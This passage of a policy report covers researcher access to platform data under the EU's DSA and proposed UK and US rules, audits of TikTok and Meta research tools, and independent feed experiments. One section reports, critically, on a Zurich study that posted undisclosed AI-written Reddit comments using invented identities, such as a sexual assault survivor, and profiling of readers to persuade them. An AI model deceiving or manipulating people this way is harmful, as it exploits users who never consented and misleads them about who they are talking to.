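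| Which data | Public data, and non-public data needed to study systemic risks | Information for research on online safety | Data the NSF finds necessary, except private messages, biometric data and precise location; public archives |
| Who decides | The platform for public data; a national regulator for non-public data | Ofcom or another body | The NSF and the FTC |
| Protection from lawsuits | The Commission bars platforms from applying scraping bans to eligible researchers; EU courts have not ruled on this | None in the power itself | Safe harbour in the statute |

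PATA offers the clearest protection from lawsuits and would make it easier to check published findings. Researchers could keep enough information for their peers to repeat a study with the agencies' approval, whereas the EU's vetted researchers cannot show their data to reviewers. The EU's law covers search engines as well as social media, and it is the only one of the three that researchers can use now.

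However, a law does not guarantee good data. NetLab UFRJ's *Data Not Found* (2026), produced with the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy, scored access to 15 platforms in the EU, the UK and Brazil. It found transparency uneven and often limited in all three.

### Using the EU routes from outside

Under the Commission's decision against X, researchers in Britain and the United States can request public data if they study risks inside the EU. For non-public data, researchers must have a link to a research organisation, with no stated requirement that it be in the EU. A university in London or Chicago therefore appears eligible, though no team from outside the EU is known to have applied successfully. The university would have to apply directly to the coordinator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, because its own country has no coordinator.

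EU rules on transferring personal data are a further obstacle. The EU treats British data protection law as adequate, so transfers to a British university are fairly simple, but an American university would usually need extra contractual safeguards. Keeping the data in a secure environment in Europe might not avoid this, since viewing it from the United States can also count as a transfer.

The DSA's firmest limit on access is the purpose of the research. A British team could not use the DSA to study a British general election for its own sake, and an American team could not use it to find out how X's algorithm affected voters in Ohio.

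## What official research tools leave out

European researchers who qualify for public data usually get it through a tool that the platform runs. TikTok offers its Research API, and Meta offers the Meta Content Library, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads and public WhatsApp channels. The European Commission has preliminarily found that both companies' tools often supply partial or unreliable data, and several research teams have tried to measure how much is missing.

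### Working with the TikTok Research API

Research teams apply to TikTok with a proposal. According to TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the lead researcher can add up to nine collaborators. TikTok reviews each of them, and colleagues at another institution need a separate application. An approved team might then request every video with a certain hashtag from the first half of January. Each request returns up to 100 records, with details such as the creator, date and numbers of views, likes, comments and shares.

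TikTok allows a research team 1,000 requests a day, enough to collect at most 100,000 videos or comments. *The Tone of Awareness* (2026), a study of mental-health videos, cites an estimate that TikTok carries about 269 million new videos a day. At 100,000 a day, a team would need more than seven years to collect one day's videos. TikTok says it cannot grant exceptions to the quota.

Researchers outside universities have to use TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment, where they run their analysis on TikTok's systems and receive only aggregated results. TikTok can monitor everything they do there, and its employees check larger queries before releasing the results, so a charity investigating TikTok has to show the company its analysis before seeing the answer.

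### Working with the Meta Content Library

Researchers who apply to Meta for data access need a link to a university or a non-profit research body. Meta's *Get access* explains that CASD, a French centre for secure data access, reviews the applications, so Meta does not choose the researchers. Meta also does not ask to see papers before publication.

Approved researchers can use a website to search posts or a program to query them through the library's API. They must use the API inside one of two secure environments. Meta's is free, and the other belongs to the Social Media Archive (SOMAR) at the University of Michigan, which since January 2026 has charged new teams $1,000 to start and $371 a month, or $5,452 for the first year. Researchers cannot take raw data out of either environment. SOMAR staff review every table and chart before releasing it. They ask for ten working days' notice, according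 to SOMAR's *FAQ*.

Meta's environment deletes researchers' results and local files on the first day of each month so that researchers do not keep posts users have since removed. SOMAR requires its researchers to delete removed posts every 180 days. According to SOMAR, approved projects on systemic risks in the EU are exempt from both rules.

Researchers can download some posts from the website, but Meta's pages are inconsistent about which ones. Meta's *Data dictionary* gives the minimum follower count for an Instagram account as 100 in one place and 25,000 in another.

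### What users saw and what researchers could retrieve

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded the posts shown to two sockpuppet accounts and then looked for the same posts in the official tools between March and June 2025. The Instagram account scrolled through the Explore feed from July to November 2024, before and just after the US presidential election. The TikTok account scrolled through the For You feed in January and February 2025, around Germany's federal election. A language model rated each post for relevance, and the accounts liked the relevant ones, which steered later recommendations towards politics. The accounts collected over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours, along with all the data that the platforms sent to the browser.

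One classification divides the limitations of official research tools into scope narrowing (posts the tools omit), metadata stripping (details missing from the posts researchers do receive) and operational restrictions (limits on how much data researchers can collect and how they can use it).

| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | | |
| Recommended posts that researchers could retrieve | About 50% | About 75% |
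| Posts excluded by account rules | 49.35% (under 25,000 followers) | 0.64% (creators under 18) |
| Posts no longer online when rechecked | Not reported | 17.7% to 23.3% |
| Delay before new material appears | Up to 4 days for new accounts | Up to 48 hours |
| **Metadata** | | |
| Data fields available per post | 100 of 236 (42%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |
| **Operation** | | |
| Maximum volume | 500,000 records a week | 100,000 records a day |

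Bekavac and Mayer add that neither tool includes live broadcasts or Instagram's short-lived "stories". They inferred this from the delays, because their accounts recorded neither format. Meta says that in November 2024 it added story highlights, which users keep on their profiles.

#### Missing posts

Meta has since relaxed the rule behind the Instagram figure. Meta required 25,000 followers while the sockpuppet was collecting posts, but lowered the threshold to 1,000 five days after collection ended and to 100 a year later. In the sample, 11.45% of posts came from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and 2.47% from accounts with fewer than 100.

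The estimated 50% loss may also be too high for 2024. Bekavac and Mayer appear to have applied the threshold to every account in the feed, but Meta's changelog says it applied to personal accounts. Business and creator accounts of any size were already in the library. The 50% figure is therefore a better estimate of what researchers could not download than of what they could not view.

Most of the missing TikTok posts had probably disappeared from the platform itself. When Bekavac and Mayer rechecked their sample on 4 March 2025, 76.66% of the posts were still online, close to the 75% they could retrieve through the API. The losses still matter for research because 32.5% to 42% of the vanished posts, depending on the date of the check, had already drawn more than 100,000 plays.

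TikTok could tell researchers why each deleted post is missing without sharing the post itself. For example, it could say whether the user deleted the post or TikTok removed it for breaking a rule. Neither company currently gives a reason.

#### Missing details

The metadata figures are rougher. The 83% loss on TikTok comes from a count that another team made in July 2023, and the Instagram comparison covers a single post. Counting fields also gives a trivial display setting the same weight as a moderation decision.

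The Content Library does not return the fields "gen_ai_detection_method", "integrity_review_decision" and "sharing_friction_info", which Instagram sent to the browser. Meta does not document these fields, but their names suggest that they record how Instagram detected AI-generated content, what its moderators decided and whether it made the post harder to share. The first field could be particularly useful for measuring AI-generated images, since Instagram may have examined the original file.

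#### Limits on volume

Bekavac and Mayer report that Meta allows only 1,000 queries a week. According to Meta's *Rate limiting and query budgeting*, that limit now applies only to queries that include photos or videos in an outside environment such as SOMAR's. It would still constrain a study of AI-generated images there, but researchers can run up to 60 ordinary searches a minute.

Meta's separate weekly limit of 500,000 comments is low for studying popular posts. One researcher would need more than six weeks to collect the about 3.2 million comments on the most discussed post in the sample.

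#### How far the results can be trusted

Bekavac and Mayer could look up each TikTok video by its identification number. Meta's library replaces Instagram's identification numbers for posts and creators with its own, so they had to find each creator and then search for the post's caption within a range of dates. They checked 114 posts by hand because 79 had no caption and 35 shared a caption with another post. If a caption search failed to find a post that the library held, they would have counted it as missing. Meta's search ignores mentions of other accounts, which may have made such failures more common.

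The study used one account per platform, each during a different election, so its percentages may not hold for other users. Bekavac and Mayer reply that their accounts don't need to behave like typical users, because the study compares the same posts in two places. That comparison is good evidence that the gaps exist, but their size depends on the feed, since a follower threshold removes far more from a feed of small activist accounts than from one full of celebrities.

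The study may also have broken both companies' terms, which forbid scraping and restrict combining research data with outside data. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge this but argue that nobody could find the gaps in a platform's tool by using that tool alone.

### Other audits of TikTok's tool

In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) started with about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that users had donated. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The team scraped TikTok to see which of these were still public, then tried the API again.

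About 36% of the 70,239 videos were no longer public, and the team eventually retrieved another 18%. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of all the donated videos, were public but unavailable through the API. Many were advertisements or videos from creators in Canada, which TikTok's documentation lists as excluded. The team found no explanation for about 15,000 videos, or 6% of the full collection. TikTok's own videos were missing too, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to the bill to ban the app in the United States.

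The team also found a fault in how the API handled requests for many videos at once. If a batch of 100 included a video that was no longer public, the API sometimes left out public ones as well. Requesting videos one at a time avoided the problem but used up the daily quota. Bekavac and Mayer's accounts were shown 200 to 300 posts in a day's browsing, so 1,000 single requests a day would cover only three to five such accounts.

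Donated histories may not be typical, so Entrena-Serrano and colleagues also requested ten videos by each of 339 creators whose videos TikTok was recommending in Germany. They retrieved all ten for 69.3% of the creators and none for 1.5%, including the British newspaper The Sun. TikTok received the report in advance and agreed to discuss it, but had not publicly explained the gaps when the report appeared.

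*What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports a worse result from an earlier test, in which the API delivered at most 65% of 72,000 requested videos. This shortfall is easier to explain because TikTok's documentation says that deleted and private videos count towards the number requested even though researchers do not receive them. The API returned fewer of the older videos, which fits that explanation because users have had longer to delete them.

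Some failures are obvious. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* describes server errors that blocked access to data from periods of a few days to months, mostly in 2021 and 2022. The failed requests still counted against the quota.

Out-of-date numbers are harder to notice. TikTok says its API often shows lower view counts than the app because searches use archived data that can take up to ten days to update. A team that collects data on election day may therefore miss many of the views that videos gained in the last week of the campaign.

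### Meta's own tests

Meta has published much better results for its library. In December 2024, the company searched the library for about 50 English words and compared the results with an internal database. Meta's *Search quality approach* reports a median recall of 99%, meaning a typical search returned 99% of the posts it should have. For downloadable posts, recall was 91%.

These results are compatible with Bekavac and Mayer's. Meta tested whether researchers can find the posts that its rules include in the library, while Bekavac and Mayer tested how much of a user's feed those rules include. Meta says its visibility rules are complex and that the library leaves out some posts people can see on the platform, such as those restricted to one country.

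Meta also checked whether the posts its tool returned differed from the full set in engagement, exposure and the characteristics of their creators. It found no statistically significant difference in 95% of the tests for Instagram posts, but in only 60% of those for Facebook posts. Some of the differences may come from errors in the comparison database, as Meta suggests, and even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. Meta does not report how large the differences were, which researchers would need to know.

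### How missing posts bias an estimate

Bekavac and Mayer's TikTok sample suggests that posts do not go missing at random, so the losses can distort researchers' percentages as well as reduce their data. By 4 March 2025, only 53.57% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79.15% of the others. Political posts had made up about 9.7% of the feed but, at those rates, would make up only 6.8% of the surviving posts. A researcher who collected the posts in March would therefore have underestimated the political share by almost a third. "Political" may be a narrow category here, because the language model rated TikTok posts by how strongly they supported one party, the far-right Alternative for Germany.

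The same error would affect estimates of AI-generated content if AI-generated posts disappeared faster than others. None of these audits tested whether they do, but it is plausible because platforms remove spam and some deceptive AI content. Suppose users see 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 are AI-generated, and a research tool omits 40% of the AI-generated posts and 15% of the others.

| | AI-generated posts | Other posts | Total | AI-generated share |
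|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users saw | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| The tool omits | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Researchers receive | 1,200 | 6,800 | 8,000 | 15% |

The researchers would report 15% when the true share was 20%. In general, if *p* is the true share, *a* is the fraction of AI-generated posts that the tool returns and *b* is the fraction of other posts, then:

measured share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

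The measured share is correct only if *a* and *b* are equal, so that they cancel out. If they differ, collecting more posts makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error.

Knowing the tool's overall coverage does not solve the problem either. Suppose the researchers know only that 2,000 of the 10,000 posts are missing. The true share could be anywhere from 12% (1,200 / 10,000), if none of the missing posts were AI-generated, to 32% (3,200 / 10,000), if all of them were.

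Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. If the platform began removing more AI-generated posts after people had seen them, and the tool went from omitting 40% of AI-generated posts to omitting 60%, their measured share would fall to 10.5%. Researchers might report that users were seeing less AI-generated content when users were seeing as much as before.

Researchers could correct the estimate if they knew both return rates. Dividing 1,200 by 0.60 and 6,800 by 0.85 recovers the original 2,000 and 8,000 posts. But to learn those rates, they need their own record of what users saw, made before any posts disappeared, and they usually have to collect it by scraping.

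### Why the tools do not show who saw a post or why

Even a complete version of either tool would not show who had seen a post. Meta's library gives one total for each post, which counts every time the post appeared on a screen, including repeats to the same person. A post with a million views may have reached a million people once or 100,000 people ten times each. Meta shows no total for posts with 100 views or fewer.

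Researchers could settle the matter with a separate record of each appearance, but these records are people's viewing histories, which fall under the EU's procedure for non-public data.

The recommender system scores a post separately for each user, so the same post may appear first in one person's feed and never in another's. To explain a particular placement, researchers would need that user's score for the post, the scores of competing posts and the version of the algorithm in use, none of which either tool supplies.

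Researchers could partly fill the gap by combining the tools with feeds that volunteers donate. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues did this on TikTok, where they could look up each donated video by its number. Meta makes this much harder because its library does not accept post addresses, and its *Frequently asked questions* states that researchers may not upload outside data to its secure environment. TikTok's terms also restrict the method by forbidding researchers to combine its data with outside information about individual users.

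Some companies would prefer to run the analysis themselves. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, report that platform representatives suggested letting researchers propose hypotheses for the platforms to test. The companies could then use viewing histories without releasing them, but outsiders would have to trust the companies' account of the study conditions. As an example, the paper cites academic studies conducted with Meta around the 2020 US election, which did not reveal that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms during that period. A later independent analysis concluded that the research had made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were.

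## Studying platforms without their cooperation

Researchers can record what reaches users' screens themselves instead of relying on a company's tools or its account of its own experiments. They can run invented accounts, ask users for copies of their data, install software in volunteers' browsers, or pay a panel of people to share their browsing. These methods are still useful when researchers have official access. In the lecture that Bruns reports, Katrin Weller said researchers should combine access under the DSA with scraping and data donation.

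### Sockpuppet accounts

Researchers who use sockpuppet accounts, as Bekavac and Mayer did, record a feed as the platform delivers it. They therefore keep posts that users or moderators later delete, and they do not have to collect any real person's viewing history.

Researchers who run their own accounts control what each account does, so they can test what the recommender system responds to. Suppose a team opens 40 TikTok accounts on identical phones in one city. Half like videos from one party, half like videos from its rival, and all 40 otherwise behave the same way. If the second group then receives more AI-generated videos, by a wider margin than chance would produce, the likes caused the difference. The team needs many accounts in each group because two accounts with the same history can still receive different feeds.

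This experiment would not show how many real users see AI-generated videos, since nobody outside TikTok knows how many people have histories like those of the 40 accounts. It could not show whether the videos change anyone's mind either. Platforms also search for fake accounts and may close them during a study.

Creating a fake account usually breaks a platform's terms, so the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. The Commission's decision against X protects eligible researchers who scrape public data, but it is less clear whether a platform must also allow them to use fake accounts to do it.

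### Data donation

Data donors provide the histories of real people, which sockpuppets lack. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, normally free of charge and within a month. Many platforms offer a download button for this purpose. A donor downloads the file, removes anything too private to share, and sends the rest to the researchers.

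The file can include activity in phone apps, which a browser extension cannot record. It can also cover months before the donor heard of the study, when the study could not have affected their behavior. A team could use such files to count how many AI-generated videos each donor watched before an election and compare the counts with the donors' survey answers. The comparison would not establish that the videos changed opinions, because people who already like a candidate watch more videos praising that candidate.

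The company decides what goes into the file that a user donates. A viewing history may omit posts that the user scrolled past, and it rarely includes the reason the platform recommended a post. It often contains links instead of the videos themselves, so researchers have to retrieve the videos later and cannot recover those that have disappeared. Donors are also volunteers, and people who watch extremist material may be the least willing to hand over a record of it.

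This is legally the safest of the methods for a research team because the user obtains the file by exercising a right. The team must still protect other people whose names or messages appear in the file, and scraping the linked videos carries the usual risks.

#### The proposed limit on access requests

That right may soon become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. One amendment would change Article 12(5) of the GDPR, which lets a company refuse a request or charge a reasonable fee if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*, companies could also refuse or charge a fee when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data".

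Data donors could easily fall under that wording, since they request their data to help a study. If 500 volunteers asked TikTok for their histories in the same week, TikTok could argue that the project was using the right of access for another purpose. A fee of €10 per request would add €5,000 to the study's cost, and if TikTok refused the requests, few volunteers would go to court.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objects that the amendment would let companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests that people now use to uncover discrimination and unlawful profiling. The privacy organisation noyb (2026) recommends rejecting it. The change would affect workers as well as academics. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, points to Uber drivers who used access requests to defend their rights.

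Donors could reasonably reply that giving their own data to a university is not obviously an abuse. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of dental records without giving a reason, even if the patient wanted them for a claim against the dentist. But the amendment would change the law that the court was interpreting. An opinion on the proposal, summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, would link abuse to abusive intention. Companies could then reject requests filed to harass them, while donors acting in good faith would keep their right.

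Data donation would continue on some platforms even if the Commission's wording became law. The EU's Digital Markets Act separately requires Meta, Google and TikTok's owner, among others, to let users export their data for free. X is not subject to this requirement because the Commission decided in 2024 not to designate it under the Act.

The amendment is still a proposal. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on their position on the whole package, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate the final text with the governments, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

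### Browser extensions and user panels

A browser extension can copy a real person's feed as it loads, so the record reflects that person's history on the platform and keeps posts that are later deleted. Its main weakness is that it works only in a browser, usually on a computer, while many people use social media mostly on their phones.

It also requires a lot from volunteers. Gauthier and colleagues offered participants extra money to run an extension that saved 100 posts from each of X's two feeds. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 784 (13%) ran it. By contrast, almost half of those who finished the study let the team collect the public list of accounts they followed.

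Survey companies maintain panels of people who agree to long-term tracking, so they don't have to recruit new participants for every study. Snurb's *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (2026) describes a project by Ross Dahlke that used the browsing records of about 1,100 members of a YouGov panel. The records covered the 2020 and 2024 US elections, from four weeks before each election to one week after. Such records let researchers compare elections and link visits to the visitor's age and politics. A list of web addresses shows that someone opened an article, but not which posts appeared in the feed that led them to it.

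A volunteer's consent does not bind the platform. Facebook, for example, disabled the NYU Ad Observatory team's accounts even though its volunteers had agreed to share their data. On X, a very large extension study might also trigger the charge of $15,000 per million posts. Participants in the experiment described next viewed an average of 158 posts a day, so X would have to combine the views of more than 6,300 such people to reach a million posts in 24 hours.

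### Reordering the feed on X

Browser extensions can change a feed as well as record it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party more. They ran the experiment on X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, without the company's help.

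When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then returned the feed in a new order. This process added about three seconds to the feed's first load.

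The team randomly assigned participants to one of two experiments and, within each, to a treatment or control group. For three days the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one treatment group and inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's political side for the other. The control groups ran the same extension with the same delay but saw posts in X's order.

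The table compares each treatment group with its control group. Participants rated their emotions and their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth, the day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
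| Warmth, while using the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The final version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, also reports a shift of about two points and no detectable difference between the parties.

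A change of two points out of 100 is small, though Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American partisans' feelings towards each other took about three years to cool by that much. The intervals for the final survey come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. But the team registered its plan in advance, and opposite treatments moved feelings in opposite directions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Participants also don't seem to have guessed what the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

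It is unclear how long the change lasts. The team asked its final questions one day after the experiment, by which time the effects on emotions were no longer detectable. The sample was also limited to Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. It did not test whether X's algorithm increases hostility, because the control group's feed came from that algorithm and nobody received a feed without an algorithm.

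### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues had made that comparison a year earlier by randomly assigning people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. They found a conservative shift of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This estimate is based on only the 1,206 of 4,965 participants who had used the chronological feed before the study.

In that group, people the team moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

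The saved feeds suggest how this happened. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts from political activists. It contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who tried the algorithm also followed new accounts during the experiment. As a result, their chronological feeds afterwards contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not tried it.

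People who choose a chronological feed are unusual, since X shows the algorithmic one by default. Those in the study were somewhat older and better educated than the other participants. The result held when the team adjusted for such differences, but the team could not adjust for traits it did not measure, such as a wish to control what one reads. The finding may therefore not apply to most X users. It also may not describe X today, because the experiment took place in 2023, a year before Musk endorsed Trump.

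Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties, but Piccardi and colleagues did. The results are compatible because the extension Piccardi and colleagues used targeted hostile posts and changed little else, while the X algorithm that Gauthier and colleagues studied changed the whole mix of posts, adding entertainment as well as politics.

### The Meta 2020 election studies

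The largest experiments on feeds came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US election. Professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that Meta said it had no power to restrict the findings but was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods.

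In July 2023, UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* announced the first four papers and reported that they showed algorithms strongly affect what people see, but that changing the algorithms did not sway political beliefs. One of the four, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, described the experiment that detected no change in political attitudes after three months of a chronological feed. Participants given that feed did spend much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political and untrustworthy content.

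*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) used the same partnership to measure exposure to sources that repeatedly published falsehoods. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu gives the main figures in the UTS analysis *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Across 231 million adult US Facebook accounts, such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw. But 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of this content. These sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of users saw from pages and groups.

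The researchers then removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. None of the ten outcomes they measured on each platform changed, including belief in false claims and hostility between parties.

Rizoiu calls the study good science but doubts some of the conclusions people may draw from it. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so the measure missed anything they overlooked. The treatment was also mild, removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day, or 1.2%. On X, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed before the extension pushed nearly all of them down. This difference may help explain why only one of the experiments found an effect, although they also measured different kinds of content.

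#### The emergency ranking changes

Meta introduced 63 emergency measures during the chronological-feed experiment to make untrustworthy news less visible on Facebook, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* The control group therefore used a temporarily altered algorithm, which Guess and colleagues did not mention in their paper.

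This matters most for the claim that the algorithm protects users from misinformation. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimated from another Meta dataset that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency measures. If that fall applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would normally have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (1 − 0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.22).

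The real correction is probably smaller, because the experiment began on 24 September and the decline began only in early November. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that other events around the election may have affected their estimate.

The finding on attitudes is less vulnerable because the emergency measures probably widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, and there was still no detectable change in opinion. But nobody knows what the experiment would have found with Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

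The participants disagree about how open Meta was. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Wagner had earlier described the arrangement as "independence by permission". The academics accepted that readers should not apply their results to algorithms outside the study period.

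### What researchers gain and lose by working alone

Independent researchers can test changes that a company does not want to test, and they do not need its consent to start. This matters because companies rarely agree to collaborate, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes. Tucker, who co-directs CSMaP at New York University, has led the main exception, so the point comes from experience.

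An extension that records the control group's feed can also help researchers notice if the platform changes its algorithm during a study. Piccardi and colleagues had such a record for every day of their experiment, whereas Gauthier and colleagues had samples from a minority of participants at the beginning and end. In the Meta project, outsiders could estimate the effect of the emergency measures only because Meta had released a separate dataset, which it has not updated since 2022.

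The greatest disadvantage of studying platforms without their cooperation is smaller samples. If the heaviest consumers of untrustworthy sources make up 2.5% of users, a panel of 1,100 people would contain about 28 of them, too few to study as a group. Meta's records covered more than five million such users. Larger samples also make it possible to detect smaller effects. Piccardi and colleagues designed their experiments to detect changes of 2 to 2.5 points. With 16,000 participants instead of 727, all else equal, they could have detected a change about a fifth as large.

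Independent researchers also have to work with what the platform delivers. Piccardi and colleagues could not search X for hostile posts to insert, so they used posts from other participants' feeds. A platform company can rebuild the ranking itself, apply it on phones as well as computers, and check who used it. Gauthier and colleagues had to ask participants whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and 85% said they mostly or always had.

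The best evidence would come from an experiment on the platform's own systems, with a public log of every ranking change during the study. Bagchi and colleagues note that academics register their plans in advance, but platforms do not register significant changes to their algorithms. Keeping such a log would take a company little effort, and it would have prevented most of the argument over the 2020 results.

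### Research ethics and the Zurich experiment on Reddit

The people in the X experiments had agreed to take part. Researchers who say they were from the University of Zurich ran a study without users' consent on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, they posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots made more than a thousand comments. Some comments were written as if by a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

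The forum has a built-in measure of persuasion, because users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers compared different kinds of AI comment, including some for which a second model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so the reply could appeal to that person. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments won deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the draft also noted that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

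The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company removed the accounts and sent the university formal legal demands. The university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

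A university ethics committee reviewed the project in advance, its spokeswoman told Ho (2025). It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning.

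The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. They had a point about realism, since a political campaign that uses bots will not disclose them, and people may argue differently if they know they are talking to a machine. But this does not justify inventing a history of sexual assault to persuade people who may be survivors themselves.

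The deception also weakened the science. If a user changes their mind after reading a supposed survivor's story, the false testimony may have persuaded them more than the AI's reasoning, and a human liar might have done equally well. The comparison with ordinary commenters cannot separate these explanations, because those commenters were not all making the same effort and presumably did not invent identities to suit each reader.

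Researchers can get some of the same realism with consent. They could recruit forum members who agree that some replies over the next three months may come from AI, without telling them which, and explain everything afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues did something similar when they told participants only what was essential about the study's purpose. These volunteers would be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study might underestimate how persuasive undisclosed AI is. OpenAI has instead had its models answer past posts from r/changemyview and asked human judges to compare the replies with those that people wrote. This harms nobody on the forum, but it measures how persuasive the judges find the replies, not whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

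The Commission's ruling against X and the American safe-harbour proposal both concern data collection, so neither would protect a study like Zurich's, in which researchers posted messages to unwitting people. Such a study needs a different kind of permission, at least from the forum's moderators. The university has since said that its ethics committee will review such projects more strictly and that researchers should coordinate with online communities before experimenting on them.

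## Access to chatbots and other AI services

Chatbot conversations are private, so only the company running the chatbot has the full record, and there is no public count of how many people received a particular answer.

The answers also vary by chance, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot endorses a candidate in 2% of its answers to a question. A researcher who asks once will probably miss this. Asking about 150 times would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one endorsement (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Putting 50 such questions to three chatbots would take 22,500 queries, too many to type by hand.

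Testing a chatbot's answers to opening questions would cover only the start of each conversation. A voter may ask ten follow-up questions, and each answer depends on everything before it. Researchers cannot test every possible conversation, so they need to know which ones people have.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, making it the first chatbot subject to the law's strictest rules. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but it defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains briefly that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, including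 by searching the web.

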